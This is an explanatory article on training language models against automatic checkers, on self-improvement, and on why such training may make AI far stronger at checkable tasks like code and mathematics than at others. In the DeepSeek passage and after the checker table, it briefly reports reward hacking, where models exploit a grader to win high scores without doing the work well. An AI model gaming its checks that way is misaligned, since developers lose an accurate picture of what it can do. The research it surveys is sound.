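# Uneven AI capability from self-improvement that depends on checking

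## Background: checking answers, self-improvement and uneven skill

AI systems now improve largely by practice. A language model makes many attempts at a problem, a check separates the good attempts from the bad, and training makes the good ones more likely. This works best where checking is quick and easy, as in programming and mathematics, so it may be producing systems that are superhuman in those fields and much weaker elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how long this gap would last and how much it would matter.

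### Learning from a check

Language models learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. It picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming this way, but it is learning to continue text, and a likely continuation may still be a wrong answer. In post-training, developers make the pretrained model useful. For some years their main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

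*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly released family of models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a training method that has since become central. RLVR keeps the setup of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the preference model with an automatic checker, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else.

Suppose a problem asks for a program that takes a list of daily temperatures and returns the length of the longest warming streak. Whoever set the problem has also stored some test cases: lists with known answers, including awkward ones such as an empty list. The Chinese company DeepSeek laid out what happens next in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 separate attempts, each a stretch of reasoning followed by a program. The training system runs every program against the test cases. Say that four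 programs pass and earn a reward of 1, while twelve fail and earn 0. The algorithm then scores each attempt against its own group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all 16 rewards. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt scores about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. This arithmetic ignores DeepSeek's additional reward for correct formatting. The update makes the tokens in passing attempts more probable and those in failing attempts less probable, with a limit on how far any one update can move the model.

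DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each, for about five million attempts in total. It gave the model no worked human solutions to imitate during this phase. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The same arithmetic shows where the method stalls. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the update has nothing to reinforce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, accordingly locates the main difficulty of RLVR in exploration: successes may be rare, and the model has to stumble on some before it can learn from them. (Theorists study a related effect called sharpening, in which self-training shifts probability towards answers a model can already produce and already rates highly.)

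A checker is whatever judges an attempt. It can be a test suite, a proof assistant, a person or another model, and many papers call it a "verifier". A checker that is itself a trained model is a learned grader, and it often scores against a written list of criteria. DeepSeek did not use learned graders for mathematics and code because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs, where models exploit the grader to get high scores without doing the work well. No program could judge answers to general requests, so DeepSeek trained a helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of responses. But it used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking again.

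*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, gave much the same ranking eighteen months later. It put proof checkers first because they accept only valid proofs. Tests and compilers come next; they are dependable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned graders rank lower because they are limited by their own competence and can be gamed. A model's confidence in its own answer ranks last. The checkers that are easier to run and less reliable also cover the most tasks.

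### Three things called self-improvement

Chen and colleagues complain, with some justice, that the literature uses one vocabulary for very different ambitions. At least three deserve separate treatment.

A model can train on its own filtered outputs. In the simplest method, developers sample many solutions, keep those that reach the right answer, train the model on them and repeat the process. RLVR is a related but more complex method. The improvement is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so every later user benefits from it.

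A model can also improve its work while it runs. It drafts something, looks for faults and revises, usually with its weights fixed. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, expresses the difference as two formulas. Training, m₁ = I(m₀, D), takes a model m₀ and a dataset D and produces a new model m₁. Refinement, r₁ = R(r₀, c), takes a response r₀ and some context c and produces a better response r₁. The two can overlap. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) includes methods that adjust the weights temporarily for a single query, and developers can add refined responses to the next training set.

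Checking matters as much here as it does in training. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes having a model build a test suite and then spend a very long time improving its program against it. The model still makes poor decisions, but failing tests expose many of them and it can try again. Without a check like this, revisions tend to become repetitive. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment that put models from three providers through ten rounds of self-criticism with no outside feedback. New information per round fell by 55%, and a single checking step in the third round was enough to restart progress.

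The most ambitious sense of self-improvement is AI doing the research that builds the next model. People usually mean this by recursive self-improvement, since each model would help make a better successor. Parts of it already happen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, though choosing goals remained a clear weakness. Chen and colleagues report a system that ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no human in the loop. It proposed changes, launched training runs and decided what to keep, and its result placed eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. People had chosen the objective and the space of options beforehand, which is a large part of a research lead's job.

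### Why checking is often the easier part

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Solving a hard sudoku can mean trying and abandoning many candidate digits, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once. The same is true of mathematical proofs. Finding a proof may take years, but once a mathematician or a model has written it in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a small trusted program can confirm that every step follows from the rules. The program needs no insight to do this, though it cannot check whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant to prove.

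The AI researcher Jason Wei, in his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that people can make some tasks easier to check by preparing in advance. Reading unfamiliar code for errors is slow, but once somebody has written good test cases, a machine can check every later attempt in seconds. An answer key does the same for a competition problem.

Other tasks are harder to check. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. He also points out that a diet of only bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

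Business strategy is even harder to train a model on. Andrej Karpathy writes in *Verifiability*, a short post from November 2025, that to practise a task a model needs to be able to start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. A company cannot rerun a year with a different plan. It gets only a handful of attempts per decade, and its eventual profits depend on luck and competitors as well as on the quality of the plan. Helen Toner uses business strategy as an example in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, because nobody has a good way to tell now which strategy will look right years later.

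Feedback on a research agenda is also delayed, and a laboratory that spends two years on one problem never learns what the rejected problems would have yielded. Chen and colleagues distinguish between judging a proposed direction and deciding which questions to consider. Judging a direction resembles checking, and researchers have begun to build benchmarks for it. One benchmark uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with reviewers' soundness scores as the reference, and the twelve leading models tested on it were too optimistic. Deciding which questions to consider is different because any checker takes the question as given. The ability to choose worthwhile problems, approaches and next steps before results are in is called research judgement, or "taste".

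These cases are the two ends of a scale. A task is checkable if an attempt can be judged right or wrong quickly, reliably and with few resources. A task is hard to check if judging is slow, takes many resources or depends on expert opinion. Many real tasks have parts of both kinds. For example, tests can show that a program runs correctly, but not whether anyone should have built it.

### Uneven profiles and the forecast

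A system has an uneven profile when, compared with the human pattern, it is very strong on some tasks and weak on others. Because people are uneven too, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with a human population task by task. They call the model smooth if it is relatively strong and weak on the same tasks as people. Under that definition, a model could be worse than people at everything and still be perfectly smooth. The paper distinguishes a model's general floor, the level it reaches across all tasks, from the spikes far above it, and proposes an index that reduces the whole profile to one number.

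The term "jagged", as applied to AI capability, goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The paper uses it to describe the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks of seemingly similar difficulty where it is unreliable. On product-development work, consultants with access to GPT-4 were about 25% faster and produced better results. Another assignment required consultants to reconcile spreadsheet data with hints hidden in interview notes. On that assignment, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short course in prompting it, according to the final figures in Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

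That experiment took place in spring 2023, well before RLVR had a name. Unevenness therefore predates the training method that now gets much of the blame for it, and checking cannot be its only cause. Toner lists several others, including work that depends on context nobody has written down and work in the physical world.

What the rise of RLVR added was a prediction about where the spikes would go. Wei's version, which he calls verifier's law, holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Karpathy states the forecast most clearly, and it has two halves:

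- Where checking is cheap, as in mathematics and code, AI skill improves fast and may pass that of the top human experts.
- Elsewhere, on creative and strategic work and on tasks that need real-world context and common sense, skill lags behind.

One half of the claim can be true without the other. Training on checkable tasks might also improve skills that nobody trained (carry-over, or "transfer" in most papers), in which case the first half would hold and the lag would shrink. Karpathy allows for this, but without much confidence, and he uses the words "fingers crossed" about relying on it. Wei supports his law by observing that most of the benchmarks AI has solved were easy to check, but he also says that benchmarks which are hard to check struggle to become popular. The early evidence can therefore show fast progress on checkable tasks, but it reveals little about other tasks because hardly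 anybody was measuring progress on them.

Most of the argument is about the second half, and three views have formed around it.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Toner and Reed (2026) think the lag could last for years, because many valuable skills need feedback that comes only from slow contact with the real world.

Anthropic says that it may be short, and that research judgement may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire.

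Greenblatt thinks it is plausible that being very good at checkable work will be enough for models to speed up AI research substantially, even while their judgement stays poor.

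## How learning from checks produces an uneven profile

All three views accept that a model's gain from practice depends on how well a checker separates its good attempts from its bad ones. This dependence alone can make a model far better at one of two tasks that it started out doing equally well. It also limits how much a model can improve through practice, and researchers have argued since 2025 about where that limit is.

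### How much a checker can teach

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure of what a checker contributes. Call the model f and the checker g. J(f) is the average quality of the model's answers, which is simply its accuracy when every answer is either right or wrong. The checker scores each answer and a rule w turns the scores into weights. The simplest rule keeps every answer that scores above a threshold and discards the rest. If f[w(g)] stands for the mixture of answers that remains, the generation-verification gap is

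gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

The gap is accuracy after filtering minus accuracy before it. In self-improvement, f and g are usually the same model, which grades its own answers. The next version of the model learns to imitate the answers that pass the filter, so it should improve by about the size of the gap, minus whatever is lost in imitation.

If a model gets 20 answers in 100 right, a good checker that accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones leaves 18 right and 8 wrong. If the model then learns to reproduce that mixture exactly, its accuracy rises to 18/26, or 69%. A poor checker that accepts 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones leaves 14 right and 40 wrong, so the same retraining raises accuracy only to 14/54, or 26%. From its initial 20%, the model gains 49 percentage points with the good checker and 6 with the poor one.

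Whether a second round helps depends on the checker's mistakes. A test suite with no test for empty lists will accept the same faulty programs every time. After one round the model produces only answers that this checker accepts, so a second round discards nothing and accuracy doesn't change. If the checker's mistakes are independent from round to round, a second round still raises accuracy. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by the checker's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the good checker and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for the poor one. From starting odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, two rounds give 0.25 × 9 × 9 = 20.25 with the good checker and 0.25 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 0.49 with the poor one.

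| Checker | Start | After one round | After two, same errors | After two, fresh errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of right and 10% of wrong answers | 20% | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Accepts 70% of right and 50% of wrong answers | 20% | 26% | 26% | 33% |

Even with fresh errors, the poor checker needs seven rounds to surpass what the good checker achieves in one. The example overstates how well both checkers work, because it assumes no reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce the particular wrong answers that a checker accepts.

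Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models of many sizes by sampling 128 answers to each question and having the same model grade each one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, medium and large models could pick out their better answers if they reasoned in writing before grading. Repeating the process stopped helping within two or three rounds, as the gap fell almost to zero about as quickly in a model with 72 billion parameters as in one with 7 billion. This looks much more like the case of repeated errors than the case of fresh ones, as one might expect when a model grades its own answers. When models marked their own answers out of ten, ten was the most common mark for every model.

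The gap also depended on the subject. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right about 41% of the time, and filtering by its own grades improved this by less than one percentage point. A model that never learned a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudokus, the same model was right 9% of the time, but filtering added 17 points. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. These models could not check a sudoku perfectly, though a short program can, so how checkable a task is depends partly on the checker.

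### Sharpening and its ceiling

A model can improve by grading its own work, even though the grading gives it no new information. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain this as a way of getting at knowledge that the model already has but does not reliably use.

Language models write one token at a time, and a likely first token can lead to an unlikely answer. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question begin with "Let" and split evenly among ten different conclusions, so each has a probability of 6%. The other 40% begin with "Since" and are all identical. If the model always picks the most likely next token, it starts with "Let" and ends up with a 6% answer, even though the "Since" answer has a probability of 40%. The model can easily calculate the probability of any complete answer it is given, but finding the most probable answer is much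 harder.

Sharpening aims for the model's own top-rated answer, or in symbols

π̂(x) ≈ arg max_y r(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, r is the model's own rating and π̂ is the sharpened model. The rating could be a grade that the model writes out, but Huang and colleagues mostly study the simplest choice, the log of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. In the example, sharpening would raise the probability of the "Since" answer from 40% to nearly 100%.

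Training can only do this if the model sometimes produces its top-rated answer, y*. Huang and colleagues measure how often it does so with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over x of 1 / π(y*(x) | x)

For a single question, C is the average number of attempts the original model π needs to produce its own top-rated answer once. It is 2.5 in the example and would be a million if the top-rated answer appeared once in a million attempts. Huang and colleagues proved that any method that works only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to C. A method that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes use fewer.

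Exploration makes a model's top-rated answer easier to find but does not change which answer that is, and this limits what sharpening can achieve. If the top-rated answer is correct on 65% of questions, perfect sharpening gives 65% accuracy, and the model becomes consistently wrong on the rest. Sharpening therefore works best on tasks where the model's ratings are already a good guide to which answers are correct. They often are. When Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model rated most likely, accuracy improved for many combinations of seven models and six tasks.

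### Ways past the ceiling

An outside checker adds information that the model does not have. A proof checker accepts a correct proof even if the model gave it a low probability, and training can then make that proof the model's most likely output. Improvement is then limited by what the model can produce at all, which is a much looser limit than what it already produces most often. On one set of logic puzzles, for example, a small model in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reached 44.8% at best using its own judgement and 53.3% with an answer key.

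Search extends what a model can produce. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so the model writes roughly 10,000 steps for one success. If a checker can confirm each step separately, the model can retry each step until it passes and finish after about 20 attempted steps. Developers can then train the model on the finished solution so that it needs less searching next time.

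Repeated retraining can also bring harder problems within reach. Suppose a problem needs three techniques and the model applies each correctly 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, which is too rarely to learn from. But if easier problems need only one technique each, practice on those might raise the model's success rate on every technique to 90%. It would then solve the three-technique problem 73% of the time before ever training on it.

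A model that has learned the parts of a job can't always put them together, although that calculation assumes it can. Checking the parts is therefore not always a substitute for checking the whole. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a direct test of this on data-structure problems with exact checkers. Training on single operations often improved performance on them, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. Training on the combined problems substantially improved performance on those problems and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations.

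### Does RLVR add skills or only sharpen them?

RLVR uses an outside checker, so the ceiling on self-grading does not apply to it. But it might do little more than make a model's existing solutions more frequent, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, models did better after RLVR. As k rose into the tens and hundreds, the original models caught up with the trained ones and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained counterpart at 128 attempts.

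A model that gets 128 tries at a numerical answer may get it right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on GSM8K and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. They also saw the pattern in code, where a program is unlikely to pass every test by chance. They concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but often reduces the range of problems they can solve.

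Practice could narrow the range of problems a model can solve. For example, a model might pick at random between two strategies, one that solves 70% of a set of problems and another that solves a different 10%. It gets 40% right on the first try and 80% eventually. If training teaches it to always pick the first strategy, it gets 70% right on the first try, but further tries add nothing. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proved more generally that if each strategy is the only route to some problems, every gain in first-try accuracy makes at least one problem less likely to be solved. Liu concludes that reinforcement cannot widen what a model can solve. But the proof assumes that training doesn't change the strategies or what each can solve, which is the point in dispute.

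Some of the narrowing comes from how developers run the training. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no success to reinforce, whereas 256 attempts would include a success 92% of the time. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that ordinary RLVR makes models worse at problems like these. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them, while sharpening it on the rest, gave better pass@k than ordinary RLVR at both low and high k. The order of training matters too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

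The best evidence that RLVR can add a skill comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They adapted an old computer game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts, and training with a pass/fail reward did not improve it. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program, and they switched back to pass/fail. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

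That is hard to call sharpening in any useful sense. The result also casts doubt on the earlier negative results, because anyone who had stopped this run at step 400 would have concluded that it had failed. One of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, while DeepSeek ran 10,400. Steps vary in size between projects, so the comparison is rough, but a short run is weak evidence about what a long one would do.

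Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found a less dramatic gain. They first taught a model a set of functions that transform text strings. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the output of another, in combinations it had not seen. The skill extended to longer chains than any in its training. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

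Results from models that use tools support the same conclusion, but they are weaker than they first appear. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, the second depending on the first. Out of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the original had failed in 64 attempts and failed one that the original had solved, a net gain of four. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent's best of two attempts beat its base model's best of sixteen, but sixteen attempts is below the range where Yue and colleagues usually saw base models overtake trained ones.

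Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a good explanation of why the results disagree. They built small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training data, which was arithmetic word problems needing 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range, as Yue and colleagues had also found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, did raise pass@128 on harder problems. The benefit disappeared when training started from problems far beyond the models' ability. RLVR seems to add ability at the edge of what a model can do, and elsewhere to make existing ability more reliable.

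A model can have every skill a task requires and still not be near enough to that edge. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested three small models and found that some could reliably carry out every step of a task but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never happened to combine the steps. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to start learning.

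Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards, or either way. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% or 50%. Models that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which problem, and did not develop a new method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues would also class learning to chain steps together as improving an old strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. The label matters little for forecasting what models will be able to do if the model can now solve problems it previously could not.

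Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of its eventual limits. Still, they indicate that improvement depends on the model as well as the checker. A good checker produces fast improvement when the model already has most of the parts of a solution and sometimes puts them together. Otherwise, even a perfect checker may have nothing to reward.

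### Checkability helps twice

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts may be very useful to someone with a good test suite, but it is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. In the Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt says that tasks that are easy to check are easier for companies to train on and easier for the model to keep working at after training.

The earlier arithmetic applies both to training with a checker and to using one afterward. A model can benefit from a checker without retraining, because it can keep producing answers until one passes. Suppose training with the good checker has already raised a model's accuracy from 20% to 69%. If the model then checks its answers in use with an equally good checker that makes different mistakes, 95% of the answers it gives are right. With the poor checker at both stages, 33% are right. A model that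 started out equally good at both tasks is therefore 62 percentage points better at the one with good checkers.

Greenblatt sorts tasks into three groups:

- tasks that the model can easily check for itself while it works
- tasks that developers can check during training but the model can't easily check on the job
- tasks that are hard to check at either stage

A competition problem with a secret answer key belongs in the middle group, because the key can guide training but a model facing a new problem has no key to consult. Greenblatt, who has run large projects with AI, has the impression that performance drops much more from the first group to the second than from the second to the third. If so, much of the unevenness arises while models work, and the same model would look more or less uneven depending on whether it had tests to run. This is one experienced user's judgement, and he does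 not quantify it.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Code and mathematics have other advantages besides being easy to check, and some of these could produce much the same profile.

One explanation is the amount of training data. The internet is full of programs and worked mathematics, and models may be good at these subjects mainly because they have seen so much of them. Zhang and colleagues have the clearest evidence that this matters. They varied how often pretraining included simple problems from an unfamiliar setting, then applied the same reinforcement learning, with the same checker, to every model. Models failed to learn the setting when it made up 0.1% or less of the relevant pretraining data, but at 1% they learned to solve even its hardest problems. Greenblatt likewise suspects that good judgement comes mostly from pretraining or from practice in the relevant field, and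 Reed's argument about practice data is similar.

Another possible cause is that some tasks split into small steps. A task can be easy to check without splitting this way. With a four-digit combination lock, it is easy to check whether a guess is right, but a guess with two correct digits looks the same as one with none, so opening it can take up to 10,000 tries. By contrast, a program that passes six tests out of ten is visibly better than one that passes five. Sun and colleagues had to give their model that kind of partial credit before it could learn anything. Greenblatt points out that software also varies in this way. Much of it consists of many small jobs that a model can do and fix one at a time, while programs that depend on clever algorithms, or on many computers working together, are harder to build piece by piece.

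Commercial incentives may also make AI capabilities uneven. AI companies employ programmers, sell to programmers and want to automate their own research. They therefore have reason to build more training tasks for software than for a subject like town planning, even if both were equally easy to check. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders would need figures on how much training effort each company puts into each subject.

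Code has all of these advantages, so comparing it with business strategy can't separate the explanations. Tasks with only some of the advantages are more informative. The robot-sorting language had a perfect checker but did not appear in the pretraining data. A model still mastered one family of its puzzles, though it already knew how to program in general. Literary criticism has a vast published record but no easy way to tell good work from bad. If data coverage were the main cause, models should be about as far ahead in literary criticism as they are in code.

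Researchers could isolate the effect of small steps by comparing two kinds of software with equally good tests, one that a model can build piece by piece and one that it can't. They could study the effect of commercial attention using puzzles and obscure programming languages that are easy to check but that hardly anybody pays for. If models stayed weak at these until a company decided to train on them, and then improved quickly, commercial attention would explain when they improved, and the ease of checking would explain why they did so quickly.

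The most direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same problems with the same computing budget, reversing a different share of the checker's verdicts for each copy. If checking is the main cause, the gains should shrink roughly as the acceptance rates predict. Song and colleagues came close to this test when they kept the answering model fixed, varied the grading model, and found that stronger graders produced larger gaps. They measured the effect of filtering rather than of a long training run, but their result is still good evidence that the quality of the check matters when the subject and the model's starting ability stay the same.

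The explanations also imply different ways the unevenness might end. If the cause is missing data, companies could pay experts to write more of it. If it is commercial attention, the weak areas should improve once customers will pay for them. If it is reliance on checking, neither more data nor more demand would be enough without better checkers or skills that carry over from tasks that already have good ones.

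## The view that hard-to-check skills will lag for years

People who expect a long lag doubt that good checkers for most work will arrive soon, or that practice on code and mathematics can make up for their absence. They still expect AI to keep improving, with some skills arriving years after others. Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, thinks AI could eventually surpass people at most or all tasks and could be very disruptive long before then. Reed, a co-host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years.

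### Causes other than checking

Toner argues against two common assumptions. One is that companies will soon be able to hire an AI "drop-in remote worker" that does everything a human remote worker does. The other is that once AI automates AI research, it will quickly fix its remaining weaknesses. She doesn't think either is obviously wrong, but both leave out a period when AI is excellent at some kinds of work and poor at others, which she thinks could be long and turbulent.

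Some of Toner's reasons have little to do with checking. One of her colleagues manages finances at Georgetown, which means using several awkward web portals, working from guidance that may be out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Nobody can paste that job into a model's input the way a programmer can paste a codebase. Toner suspects that a model built to handle Georgetown's system would need rebuilding for other organisations.

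Whether an AI is ready to use also depends on whether it has opponents. The same model could be ready for a laboratory, where everyone wants it to work, but not for an army, whose enemies have good reason to make it fail.

Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds out why they don't work and builds new ones. A senior colleague could advise him over a video call, so the advice is purely cognitive work by the usual definition. But that colleague has spent 40 or 50 years in laboratories, and Toner finds it hard to imagine a model giving equally good advice without that experience.

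A model with the right logins, documents and contacts might manage the finance job without any new skill, but that access would not give it the chemist's experience. Toner's examples of AI failing are weaker evidence because they involve models from 2024 and 2025, such as a version of Claude that ran a small shop and sold metal cubes at a loss.

### Skill needs practice

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is one of the people who expect AI research to become fully automatic soon. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a probability of more than 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. Many people infer that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would follow shortly afterwards. Reed rejects that inference, for four reasons:

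1. Models get good at what they practise.
2. For most work, the data they would need for practice does not exist.
3. Learning more from each example is no help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations cannot supply the missing data.

The data would therefore have to come from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time and money.

His evidence for the first step is what AI companies pay for. Mechanize, which builds training environments (simulated tasks with a checker attached), says an engineer spends about a week on each one to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of such companies, which teach AI models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. If skill at code spread easily to other work, AI companies would have less reason to buy these environments.

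But companies might pay for direct training even if carry-over were substantial, because direct training is faster. Reed acknowledges that Mechanize appears to hope reinforcement learning will come to generalise as pretraining did around the time of GPT-2. He is unconvinced, and says AI companies would have demonstrated this by now if they could.

How long the process takes depends on how many skills have to be trained separately. The blog Wyclif's Dust raises the question of whether a model that has learned to be a town planner in Leeds would know how to be one in Bristol. Human planners who move between cities need some time to adjust, but not a new degree. If models adjust as easily, there are far fewer separate skills to train than the example suggests.

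### Depth without breadth

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, has proposed a reason why practice might improve only the skills that developers train. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, because that is what it takes to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000. Most tokens are fairly predictable from what came before, and Ord puts the realistic maximum at about 3 bits for most of training.

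In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail check, a model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a verdict. If it passes with probability p, the verdict carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time and only 0.08 when it passes once in a hundred attempts. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, the model therefore gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that a task that would take a person an hour and a half needed about a million tokens in 2025, which makes the ratio 3 million.

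He thinks the drawback of this is a lack of breadth. A model that learns to predict internet text picks up fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics whether or not its developers care about them, but reinforcement learning concentrates on tasks the developers choose. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

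The same reasoning suggests that the two kinds of skill improve along different curves. Models that imitate human writing should slow down near the top of the human range, where they run out of better examples to copy. Practice against a checker has no such limit, so hard-to-check skills could level off while checkable ones keep rising. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of a later interview, adds that there is little theory about how AI would become superhuman at skills it can't check. Anthropic, by contrast, expects research judgement to follow the same curve as earlier abilities.

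The arithmetic gives only upper limits, as Ord acknowledges. One bit about whether a program works may be more useful than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, and partial credit can carry more information than a pass-or-fail grade.

A model that learns little per token could still learn something that helps in many subjects. For example, a few bits of information could strengthen its habit of checking its own work. The Atari systems had no broad pretraining, so they had few general habits to strengthen. Experiments on whether language models carry over what they learn from one subject to another are better evidence on this point.

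Companies could try to broaden their models' skills by paying for practice in every subject. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 20% to 80% took either 100 times more computing when the model answered questions or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the cost of training. Ord estimates that they scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost, but that another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million.

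He expected perhaps one or two more cheap jumps. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. If costs keep falling, companies could afford to train on many more subjects, provided they had suitable tasks and checkers.

### Practice data that does not exist

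Reed doubts that they could get them. He asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching the current level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most work is like programming without the internet. There is plenty of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but few records of the steps people took while doing it. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself. He compares the way AI companies train models for most other jobs to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

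This is an empirical claim, and Reed calls it partly a guess. Companies can also create records that don't yet exist. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, Ord says Meta logged what its employees did at work but stopped after staff objected and information leaked. Reed suggests that an AI company could build its own factories and have workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He regards this as another slow and expensive way into the real economy, so his claim is about cost and delay rather than what is possible.

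A common reply is that models could learn from far fewer examples, as people do. A toddler who has seen a pig or two can recognise one in a line drawing. Reed answers that even a thousandfold improvement in this ability, known as sample efficiency, doesn't help if there is no data. He also thinks past progress came more from better data than from better algorithms.

Anthropic is more optimistic about algorithms. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which the company describes "compute multipliers" that build on one another. A fourfold multiplier lets it train the same model with a quarter of the computing. But a method that saves computing doesn't necessarily let a model learn from fewer examples.

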